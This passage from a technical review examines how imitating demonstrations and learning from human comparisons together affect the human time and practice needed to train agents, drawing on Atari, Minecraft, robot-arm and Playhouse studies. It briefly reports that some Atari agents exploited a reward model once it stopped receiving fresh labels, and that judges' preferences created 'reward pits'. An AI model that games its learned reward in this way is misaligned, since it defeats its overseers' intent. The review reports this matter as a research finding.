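where *T* now counts samples of practice. The horizon appears only as a power, so for a fixed *C* the exponential cost has gone. But *C* may itself grow with the horizon. In a version of the earlier example with 100 choices, a clone with 90% accuracy would still be on the right path at the last choice about once in 34,000 attempts, so *C* would be about 34,000. The theorem improves on random exploration only if the clone can already get far enough into the task.

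The method was also tested on a simulated robot arm, which the simulator rewarded for lifting either any object or one chosen object. The clones learned from 20 to 20,000 successful demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Any object: clone alone | Any object: after practice | Chosen object: clone alone | Chosen object: after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 91% | 5% | 54% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 16% | 52% |
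| 2,000 | 40% | 93% | 30% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 95% | 48% | 55% |

On the harder task, the clone's success rate ranged from 5% to 48%, but the trained agents all finished between 52% and 55%, as one would expect if coverage mattered more than the clone's score. With 20 demonstrations, the same learning algorithm without the clone's guidance reached 0% on the easier task and 29% on the harder one, even though its training data included the demonstrations. Handing control from the clone to the learner at a random moment led to about the same final success as gradually moving the handover earlier. This suggests that most of the benefit came from reaching good states rather than from the order in which the learner practised them.

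Grasping is a short task, though, and even a poor clone will often bring the arm near an object. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that a bad guide can do harm. In a maze, a guide that stood still would hold the learner back until the guide no longer controlled the episode.

### When a good explorer can ignore the clone

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) examines how much practice a clone could save a learner that already explores as well as possible, in tabular problems. The learner has a reference policy, which could be a clone, and may practise with it or with any other policy. The paper measures the reference policy's quality by comparing how often it and the best policy reach each state and take the right action there. If the best policy does so for a particular state in 20% of episodes and the reference policy in 2%, the ratio is 10. The largest such ratio over all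 states, actions and steps is *C*\*, which is 1 when the reference policy is optimal. This is a stricter requirement than that of Uchendu and colleagues, because the reference policy must sometimes take the right actions as well as reach the right states.

One strategy is to practise only with the reference policy, record the rewards, and compute a better policy from the recordings. To get within ε of the best possible reward, this takes on the order of *H*³*SC*\*/ε² episodes when ε is small. Another is to ignore the reference policy and explore optimistically from scratch, which takes on the order of *H*³*SA*/ε². Xie and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least on the order of

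$$\frac{H^3 S \min\{C^*, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Apart from logarithmic factors, then, no mixture of the two strategies can beat the better one. In their proof, the reference policy chooses evenly among a few candidate actions, one of which is best. This tells the learner which actions to ignore, but it must still try all the candidates.

The clone in the 20-choice example makes all the right choices once in eight attempts, so its *C*\* is about 8. Each choice has only two actions, so these bounds imply that an ideal explorer would do better without the clone. The million attempts in the example came from exploring at random. When each step has thousands of possible movements, *C*\* can easily be smaller than *A*, and the clone could then save a great deal of practice.

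Combining the two strategies can help if the reference policy is good only up to some point in the episode. Xie and colleagues' algorithm uses the reference policy to reach that point, explores optimistically from there, and then learns the early steps from the reference policy's data. It can outperform both simpler strategies if the reference policy covers the early steps well and few steps are left to explore. A robot trained by imitation would be in roughly this position if it reliably reached the shelf but fumbled placing the object.

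The paper contains no experiments, and its theory does not cover neural networks that generalise between states. It also assumes that the learner sees the true reward at every step, so its bounds concern how much practice the learner needs and leave open how many human judgements a reference policy saves.

### How little a comparison conveys

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that preferences provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person makes 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. Each comparison provides at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable or the person sometimes makes mistakes. The estimate is therefore reasonable.

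Demonstrations can carry more information than comparisons. An hour of Playroom control at 15 actions a second contains 54,000 actions. Even if most were so predictable that the average action carried only a tenth of a bit, the total would be 5,400 bits. Some of this information would describe the demonstrator's habits rather than the task, whereas a comparison directly records which behaviour was judged better. Bits per hour therefore can't be used to convert demonstration hours into a fixed number of judging hours.

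Comparisons convey even less when the policy almost never succeeds. Suppose a judge of the 20-choice task sees only whether each attempt succeeded. With two random attempts, both almost always fail. Reaching a pair that contains a success would take over 500,000 comparisons on average, or nearly 600 hours at four seconds each. With two attempts by the clone, exactly one succeeds in about a fifth of pairs. The average answer then carries about 0.96 bits, compared with about 0.00004 bits for the random policy.

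A judge who could see partial progress would do better with the random policy, as Christiano and colleagues' judges did with clumsy simulated robots. But extra judgements may be wasted when partial progress is also rare. Ibarz and colleagues found that in the Atari game Hero, agents without demonstrations did not improve when they received more comparisons from a synthetic annotator. They attribute such problems to poor exploration, which leaves the clips too similar.

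### Paying in labels or in computation

Imitation thus appears to save judgements by making them more informative. But a learner might also save them by choosing more carefully what to ask about. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the number of rewards a learner must request from the number of responses it must generate. They study a language model that answers prompts, starting from a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. The target is the best policy π\* after subtracting a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model. They measure coverage by

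$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where *x* is a prompt and *y* a response. Informally, this is how many responses one must draw from the reference model before a very good one turns up by chance, so a large value means poor coverage. If rewards vary by at most *R* and the penalty has weight β, *C*<sub>cov</sub> cannot exceed *e*<sup>*R*/β</sup>. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000. With β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, since a weaker penalty lets the target lie much further from the reference model.

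A common kind of learner draws two responses from its current policy, gets a reward for each, retrains and repeats. In the worst case it needs at least on the order of *C*<sub>cov</sub> rewards, or *e*<sup>*R*/β</sup> if that is smaller. If people supply the rewards, poor coverage then takes more of their time. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, for which the number of rewards needed does not depend on *C*<sub>cov</sub>. It first generates many pairs of responses and requests rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those already labelled. It then continues with pairs chosen partly by what it has learned.

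The number of responses the learner must generate still depends on *C*<sub>cov</sub>. Suppose that only one response is good and that the reference model rarely produces it. A learner can keep drawing from the reference model until that response appears. It can also search through settings of the policy's weights, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of weights. For hard problems of this kind, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework must generate about *C*<sub>cov</sub> responses, up to the same limit, unless it requests rewards for a large share of all possible responses.

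In theory, therefore, a learner can need fewer human judgements without a better starting policy. Ordinary RLHF mostly collects judgements on what the current policy produces, so it should still need fewer of them when the starting policy has better coverage. A more selective learner would instead make up for poor coverage with more computation.

These results assume that the policy can only reweight the reference model's responses using a fixed set of features, roughly like training only a network's last layer, and that such a policy can represent the target. Foster and colleagues did not test the algorithm in experiments. An agent in a house also cannot generate thousands of alternative responses without acting them out.

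### Why judging may be easier to learn than doing

A reward model contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so it is not obvious why, in the second stage, training the policy on the model's scores should beat training it on the comparisons directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, where the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

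Their experiments came out differently. They took language models that had learned to imitate human-written summaries and trained them further on human comparisons of summaries. One version learned directly from the comparisons. For another, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, generated 25 summaries of each text, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new comparison. Both versions had the same training algorithm and number of updates. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the version that used the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of human comparisons.

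Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a network can learn a reasonable reward model from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well under such simple rewards. They found that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking out good summaries. The advantage of reinforcement learning also nearly vanished when the task was to write two-word summaries, which are not much harder to write than to judge. It disappeared when the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, since a judge would need to know that summary and could write it out.

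The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one kind of task, with a language model as the judge, and other explanations may account for part of the gap. The experiments also used a fixed set of human comparisons, whereas the Atari judges kept seeing new behaviour as the agent improved. Their later judgements added information that the original comparisons lacked. An agent moving through a room can also learn to recover from its mistakes, while Swamy and colleagues note that a language model normally cannot delete what it has written.

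This explanation, if it is right, fits well with the low information rate of comparisons. A few hundred bits an hour may be enough to learn which of two attempts at shelving a cup is better, but they could not specify how to walk, grasp the cup and place it. Most of that skill would have to come from imitation or practice. Swamy and colleagues did not test this part of the argument, because all their policies began from models that had already learned to imitate.

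## How much practice and human time does imitation save?

In theory, imitation makes each judgement more informative, but the theory does not quantify the hours saved. Ibarz and colleagues measured the saving most directly, by training Atari agents on comparisons of clips and giving demonstrations to some agents but not others.

### The Atari experiment

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. Christiano and colleagues had already used six of the games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest). Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the agents could not see it.

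The agent's network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Imitation therefore works slightly differently from the cloning loss described earlier. At each recorded step, training pushes the estimate for the demonstrator's action above all the others by a fixed margin. A separate reinforcement-learning loss keeps the estimates consistent with the rewards. That loss needs a reward for every recorded step, but at the start there is no trained reward model to supply one. For this reason the agent goes through the demonstrations twice before it begins to practise:

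1. The policy trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The untrained reward model outputs small random values, which add some noise.
2. The policy plays the game, and the annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons for 50,000 batches.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, with rewards from the reward model.
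5. The main loop runs 500 times. Each round consists of 100,000 steps of practice, some new comparisons and further training of the reward model.

The agent practises for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play at 15 steps a second. The full schedule has 6,800 comparisons, and their rate falls during training to about an eleventh of its initial value. Shorter schedules have 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. Even the full schedule covers less than 1% of the agent's practice.

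Some agents only imitated, some learned only from comparisons, and some did both. Another group also received automatic labels. The researchers made these labels by pairing each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as the better one. This added 1,000 comparisons that no annotator had to judge. In most runs, a synthetic annotator supplied the other labels.

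The agents with demonstrations started from a cloned policy, and they also kept the recordings in their training data and continued to use the imitation loss throughout training. When the researchers phased that loss out, scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The cloned starting policy therefore accounts for only part of the benefit of having demonstrations in this experiment.

### Results by game

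The table gives average scores with the full schedule of synthetic labels. The recording times follow from the number of recorded steps.

| Game | Recording time | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 min | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | much lower | 35,000 |
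| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 84 min | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents made progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye only when they had demonstrations. Demonstrations also brought large gains in Hero and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the shortest schedule of comparisons did better than agents with six times as many comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations made no significant difference in Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, and they harmed performance in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest. The Enduro demonstrator was a fairly weak player whom the agents easily beat, so continued imitation held them back.

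The learning algorithm also affects how much demonstrations appear to help. Christiano and colleagues' corresponding agents, trained without demonstrations, scored 13,000 in Q\*bert with 5,500 comparisons, close to the 14,000 in the table. But they scored only 5,000 with 3,300 comparisons, so these scores vary too erratically for small differences to be meaningful.

In the four games where demonstrations helped most, agents with demonstrations also improved with more comparisons. This fits the argument that a judge's answers carry more information when the agent sometimes does well. But in Enduro, extra comparisons helped only the agents without demonstrations.

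Automatic labels raised scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. Without them, training on comparisons in Private Eye left the agent much worse than imitation alone. One possible reason is that an agent may forget, or never use, information found only in the demonstrations, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns. Automatic labels put some of that information into the reward. They are also based on the assumption that the demonstrator always plays better than the early agent. They lowered scores in Breakout because the demonstrator never tunneled the ball behind the wall, which is the best trick in the game.

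Ibarz and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the games in which their method beat imitation alone. They claim seven of the nine games in the abstract, but every game except Private Eye, or eight, in the results. They also report that the advantage held in every condition in six games. The seven may refer to the shortest schedule, since their discussion links that figure to about 1,000 comparisons.

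### The cost in hours

Ibarz and colleagues base their estimates on a rate of 750 labels an hour. At that rate, 6,800 labels take about nine hours and 1,133 take an hour and a half. Demonstrations take less time. The 17,949 recorded steps of Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to play, and the average over the nine games is 37 minutes.

The researchers conclude that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Going from 6,800 labels to 3,400 saves about four and a half hours, or nearly four after subtracting an average recording session. The saving varies widely between games. In Q\*bert, just under three hours of recording and judging produced a better agent than nine hours of judging alone. In Pong, a few synthetic labels were enough with or without demonstrations, so the 20 minutes of recording saved no time. The saving can't be meaningfully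 expressed as a ratio in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because even the full schedule was not enough without demonstrations.

These estimates don't include the hours an expert demonstrator spent learning the game or the time spent on engineering. The researchers once blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's own play, and the agent's score dropped to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

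People also have to keep judging throughout training, because in some games agents learned to exploit a reward model that no longer received new labels. In the runs with human annotators, people labelled new clips about every six hours, or every 12 or so rounds of practice. At that pace, 500 rounds take more than ten days, and somebody has to keep coming back for short sessions, which is less convenient than collecting all the labels early.

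### When people did the judging

Ibarz and colleagues did not test whether demonstrations save time for human judges, because they used human annotators only for agents that also had demonstrations. They ran each setting once, and the annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The estimate that demonstrations halve human time is based on a synthetic annotator's labels, converted to time at the rate a human labels.

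Human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, probably because the human judges gave credit for useful behaviour before it earned points. In most games the difference was small. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the agents trained on human labels did clearly worse, partly because the judges rewarded and penalised things that the score did not.

The researchers tested the effect of mistakes by making the synthetic annotator give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates similar to those of the human annotators had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Useful comparisons are rare in that game, so a few wrong answers may outweigh the right ones.

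In games that are hard to explore, demonstrations gave more consistent guidance than annotators' judgements, because a demonstration shows the whole route. Annotators can see that an agent is heading somewhere promising before it scores, and they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But these preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating some fruitless behaviour because it earned a reward.

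Human judges were less precise in Q\*bert, where players score by covering tiles. In clips shorter than two seconds, they did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two. This did little harm, since the learned reward still matched the score well over longer stretches of play.

### Practice in Minecraft

All the Atari agents practised for 50 million steps, so their final scores do not show how much practice demonstrations save. Agents with programmed rewards, such as the Atari learners of Hester and colleagues, provide better evidence of that. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment at OpenAI that used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a randomly generated world.

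The agent used a mouse and keyboard and took 20 actions a second. Even collecting a log was difficult, because the player must attack a tree for 60 consecutive steps. Baker and colleagues estimate that a naive random policy has a 1 in 2<sup>60</sup> chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion, even if the agent already faces the tree.

Many people post videos of themselves playing Minecraft, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. Researchers paid contractors to play while software logged their actions, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not trained on. The researchers then used it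 to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

The clone played poorly, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a proficient player over 20 minutes. A program rewarded each item on the way, with larger rewards for most of the later ones. Training took 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of play.

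With random initial weights, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the clone reached a reward of about 13. It learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but not to smelt iron, probably because the clone almost never did so even when it had the right materials. The researchers got further by training the clone on videos of the opening minutes of a game before reinforcement learning. The resulting agent reached a reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for people with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%.

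This comparison gives no ratio for the practice saved, because the agent without imitation had not mastered even the usual first step when training ended. The size of the gap depends partly on the reward, which gave no credit for approaching a tree or starting to chop. A person judging clips could have credited those steps, which might have helped an untrained agent get started.

In preliminary tests, reinforcement learning worked better from a clone trained on videos of early play than from one trained on contractors' recordings of house building, even though the recordings raised the clone's output of crafting tables 213-fold and the videos raised it only 2.5-fold. Without a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. While learning to chop wood, the agent had probably forgotten skills from imitation that it needed later, such as making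 a wooden pickaxe.

Imitation could not make up for every fault in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from the same project in which an agent that started from the clone still failed to craft items because the reward was subtly misleading.

Using Minecraft videos also saved human time, because people had already played those 70,000 hours for their own reasons. Paying contractors to record as much play would have cost millions of dollars. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of contractor play, costing some $2,000, would have been enough to train the inverse dynamics model. Few household tasks have a comparable supply of videos filmed from the robot's point of view.

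### How many demonstrations are enough

In the Atari study, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. For Montezuma's Revenge, that is about four minutes of play. Half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them.

Imitation in Minecraft needed far more data, probably because each Minecraft world is different, whereas the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge stay the same. Clones began to make crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours of training data. Even after further training on the house-building recordings, only the clone trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. But these figures are for cloned policies before reinforcement learning, and a weaker clone might still be an adequate starting point.

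*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) tests the effect of demonstrations later in training, when program-generated preferences are already improving a robot's policy. On a task called Lift, the initial policy scored 44.0. The score fell to 32.7 after training without demonstrations, but rose to 95.3 with 40 demonstrations and 96.7 with 120. Going from 40 to 120 also made little difference on the Can task, where the score rose from 88.0 to 89.3, but on Square it raised the score from 56.7 to 72.0. Even the runs labelled as having no demonstrations used some as references for generating the preferences, so comparisons with those runs understate the value of demonstrations.

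Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) look for a general rule in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, clones a policy from *n* demonstrations and works out how far the demonstrator's true policy could plausibly lie from the clone. It then uses comparisons to search only within that region, whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The measure of cost is regret, the total amount by which the policies tried during *T* comparisons fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, they prove that regret is at most

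$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,p_{\min}}},$$

where *p*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest non-zero probability with which the demonstrator visits any part of the task. More demonstrations reduce both terms, though the first falls slowly while comparisons outnumber demonstrations. With 1,000 comparisons, the factor √log(1 + *T*/*n*) is 2.1 for ten demonstrations and 0.8 for 1,000. It drops to 0.1 only with 100,000. The second term is large if the demonstrator rarely visits some necessary state, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

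With unlimited demonstrations the bound falls to zero, but only because Macuglia and colleagues assume that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, so a perfect clone would have nothing left to learn from judgements. That assumption fails in Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak, and more imitation can hurt performance. The proof also requires a finite number of states and a known set of features that determine people's preferences. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone.

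### Saving labels without demonstrations

An agent can also become worth judging by exploring on its own. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) take this approach in *PEBBLE* because good demonstrations are often hard to obtain. Before anyone judges it, the agent spends 10,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar situations. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where *s* is the current state and *s*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states the agent has already visited. The reward is high when the agent is far from anything it has done before, so its clips soon show more than aimless twitching. Once judging begins, the algorithm also rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes, so that old practice remains useful.

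With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic annotator, simulated walking and running robots matched agents trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The more successful method used both exploration and rescoring of past experience. In a test on a four-legged robot, rescoring brought a large gain by itself, and exploration added to it.

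Lee and colleagues also judged the behavior themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used about 900. Neither team used demonstrations, so better algorithms can sometimes save as many labels as imitation does. But undirected exploration should become less useful as tasks get longer, because most unfamiliar situations in a house have nothing to do with putting a cup on a shelf.

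Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) replaced this exploration phase with cloning in *TREND*, using one to three demonstrations for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, and report that cloning was significantly more effective. They also kept using the demonstrations throughout training, as in the Atari study, and filtered out unreliable labels, so their overall results do not isolate the effect of the starting policy. The system reached success rates of about 80% even with 40% of the synthetic annotator's answers reversed. A comparison with that error rate carries at most 0.03 bits of information, about a thirtieth as much as a reliable one, so even one correct demonstration is valuable.

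Bad behaviour can also be useful. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) recorded 50,000 steps of random actions and gave every step the lowest possible reward. They trained the reward model on these steps and added them to the agent's stored experience. The agent then practised briefly before people started judging, so that they would not spend time on behaviour already marked as bad. Some of these labels are wrong because random actions are occasionally good, but the error is small when nearly all the behaviour is poor.

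They added this step to four preference-learning algorithms, including PEBBLE, and tested each on nine simulated robot tasks with a synthetic annotator. The step significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and significantly worsened it in none. They did not compare it with starting from demonstrations. The two could be combined, since this step trains the reward model to recognise failure from random behaviour, while demonstrations are used to train the policy to succeed.

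Muslimani and Taylor also had 16 people judge agents learning to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. With 40 or 48 comparisons per agent, the extra step again improved on PEBBLE. Each person judged one agent of each kind, in a session lasting 60 to 90 minutes. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues use, the judging itself would take less than eight minutes. Instructions and waiting for the agents to train presumably filled much of the rest, so counting labels can greatly understate the time people spend.

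Studies like this are uncommon. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most robotics research still replaces human preferences with a known reward because human labels cost too much.

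## How much does training on judgements add to an imitating agent?

DeepMind's work in the Playhouse used human annotators instead of the usual synthetic ones. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people supplied 5.1 million judgements of simulated household robots and also tested the finished agents. The study compares these agents with clones that had no training on judgements, so it measures what judgements add once an agent can already imitate.

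### Two earlier agents

The 2022 agent built on two earlier agents from the same DeepMind team. In all three studies, as in the Playroom recordings, one player (the setter) gives instructions or asks questions, and the other (the solver) responds.

The 2020 agent, described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, learned from the Playroom recordings. It already combined cloning with reinforcement learning, but nobody judged whether it succeeded. Its reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recordings of people from the agent's own behaviour. If the discriminator gives probability *D* to a stretch of behaviour being human, the reward is

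$$r = -\ln(1 - D),$$

which is about 0.1 when *D* is 0.1 and 2.3 when *D* is 0.9. This method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is a form of imitation in which the agent practises. It rewards the agent for returning to situations that people would be in, so it can correct some of the drift that affects clones.

The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time and asked people to watch the resulting agents as solvers:

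| Training | Episodes that people judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20% |
| Cloning, with extra losses that link words to images | 37% |
| The same, with the discriminator's reward | 47% |
| The same, with recorded setters in half of the practice episodes | 57% |

Human solvers succeeded in more than 90% of episodes. The agents trained with the discriminator's reward did the tasks better than the clones but were worse at predicting people's actions in recordings held back from training.

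For the 2021 agent, the team dropped the discriminator and built the Playhouse, which has several randomly arranged rooms, including a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* describes 2.94 years of recorded play there, in five-minute episodes, with 778,808 different instructions. Some setters worked from prompts, such as "ask whether an object exists". Others invented their own requests, including one who asked the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock.

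The 2021 agent learned by cloning and by a self-supervised task, whose answers come from the data rather than from human labels. The network had to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same episode. "Lift a red robot", for example, usually goes with images that have something red near the middle. The agent also received a new image only 3.75 times a second and produced eight movement actions in a row each time. Performance dropped when the researchers removed either feature. The full agent succeeded about 75% as often as people did.

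### What people judged

The 2022 raters marked episodes between two people and episodes in which a clone was the solver, sometimes with a second person ready to take over.

The researchers had reason to include the agent's own behaviour. In 2020, they had trained a network to predict whether people would call an episode successful, using only episodes between people, 93% of which were successes. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would give 50%. The network scored 82% on new human episodes but only 62% on episodes by their best agent. A reward model trained only on human episodes may therefore be inaccurate on those of a clone, which fails more often and probably in different ways.

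The 364,690 marked episodes, at five minutes each, come to about 30,000 hours of footage. That is slightly more than the 2.94 years of demonstrations, although some recordings may appear in both sets. Raters could skim, so they probably spent less time than that. Each episode had 1.2 raters on average, so most were marked by only one person. By comparison, the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues needed at most about nine hours of judging per game. The Playhouse agent had to follow hundreds of thousands of different instructions, but the study does not test how many marks it needed.

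### Practice with a recorded setter

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than people could supply by giving instructions live, so the team used setter replay, a method they had introduced in 2020. The simulator recreates the house from a recorded episode and repeats the human setter's movements and words step by step. The agent takes the solver's place and can act freely, and the reward model scores what it does.

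Training starts from the clone's weights and then repeats the following steps:

1. Some computers run the agent in replayed episodes and collect 96 sequences of its behaviour, each 50 steps long.
2. Others supply 96 sequences from recordings of two people.
3. The learner computes imitation and self-supervised losses on the human sequences and reinforcement-learning losses on the agent's sequences.
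4. It adds the losses together and adjusts the network's weights.

Apart from a small KL penalty on when the agent speaks, the total loss is

$$L = B_{\text{move}} + 5B_{\text{speak}} + M + 0.5R_{\text{move}} + 0.1R_{\text{speak}} + V.$$

The two *B* terms are cloning losses for movement and speech, and *M* is the loss for matching images to words. The *R* terms are reinforcement-learning losses, which make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected and less likely if it led to less. *V* trains a new network output to predict the expected reward.

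This new output starts untrained, like the critic that damaged a competent policy in Uchendu and colleagues' experiments. The Playhouse agent kept imitating people throughout, which may have protected its skills while the new output was being trained.

Setter replay has several limits. Suppose the instruction is to put the ball in the box, and the agent asks whether the setter means the white ball or the red one. Raters are told to count this question as progress, so the agent can earn a reward for asking it. But the recorded setter cannot reply, so the agent gets no practice in using the answer. The recorded setter also moves on to the next instruction at the same point as in the original recording, even if the agent is still looking for the ball. And the agent can practise only the instructions that people recorded.

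The team therefore also tried learned setters. They cloned the setters' side of the recordings, froze the resulting policy, and used it to instruct a solver during training. In live interactions, people found solvers trained this way as good as those trained by setter replay. On recorded scenarios that people had designed to be difficult, the solvers trained with cloned setters did worse. The researchers suspected that the difficulty of the instructions explained the gap, and the two kinds of solver scored about the same on an easier set of scenarios. A cloned setter may mostly produce typical requests, which would give the solver little practice on unusual ones.

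### The gains over cloning

In one of the automatic tests, called Position, the agent must put one named object next to another. A program checks the result, but neither agent in the comparison received reward from this program. The clone improved for about 700,000 weight updates and then stopped improving. The success rate stayed flat when the researchers continued with cloning alone from that point, but roughly doubled when they added reinforcement learning.

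The trained agent also beat the clone on five other automatic tests: going to an object, lifting one, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. People who watched both agents attempt recorded instructions judged the trained one successful significantly more often, and in live sessions it succeeded 89% of the time. The human verdicts matter because an agent trained on the automatic tests' rewards did well on those tests but poorly with people.

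The learned reward rose throughout training, by similar amounts on the episodes the agent practised and on held-out episodes. This suggests that the agent was not just memorising particular houses and instructions. However, this comparison would not reveal a mistake in the reward model, because the same model scored both sets.

Trained agents also finished sooner, especially when the instruction was physical. This may be partly because a clone copies people's pace along with their actions. Players in the demonstrations were idle 69% of the time on average, presumably sometimes because they were waiting or thinking. During reinforcement learning, standing still earns no reward, and discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one.

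Judgements helped less with questions than with physical instructions. The researchers do not identify the cause, but one possible explanation is the weighting of the total loss. The reinforcement-learning term has half the weight of the cloning term for movement, but one fiftieth for speech. These ratios are only a rough guide to each term's influence, because the losses differ in size. The researchers suggest borrowing ideas from work on dialogue agents.

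The comparison on Position is fair in one respect, since both agents started from the same clone and had the same number of updates. It shows that the clone had learned what it could from its recordings by this method, and that training on judgements could improve it further. However, the second agent was also trained on twice as many sequences per update and benefited from a large amount of extra human work, which the team could have spent on more demonstrations. In the Playroom, each doubling of the recordings had raised scores on the automatic tests by about the same amount, and the 2021 study concluded that its agents would benefit from more data.

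Small, targeted sets of demonstrations had also worked well. The 2021 agent could not follow an instruction to clear a table or shelf, because nobody had recorded a demonstration of it. About an hour of demonstrations brought it close to its best possible performance. Learning to handle a new object, a drum, took less than 12 hours.

The episodes in which a second person took over would have been a natural source of such demonstrations, because they show how to recover from the agent's mistakes, much like the corrections in DAgger. The team trained the reward model on these episodes but computed the cloning loss only on episodes between two people. A clone also trained on the corrections would have been a stronger baseline. A test with equal human hours would show whether people's time is better spent marking mistakes or correcting them.

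### Larger networks

Training on judgements improved the clone more than making its network over twice as large did. The main agent, with 71 million parameters (the adjustable weights of its network), outperformed a clone with 165 million, both on the automatic tests and when people judged recorded scenarios.

However, the larger clone may have been limited by its data. The 2021 study found that networks of every size soon began to overfit the language in the recordings, learning details that did not carry over to new episodes. Larger networks still performed better with people, but the researchers expected further gains to require more recordings. The comparison also leaves out the computation used in training. The smaller agent needed a reward model built from the same components as itself and a great deal of simulated practice. Once trained, it can run without the reward model, so it still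 takes less computation to use than the larger clone.

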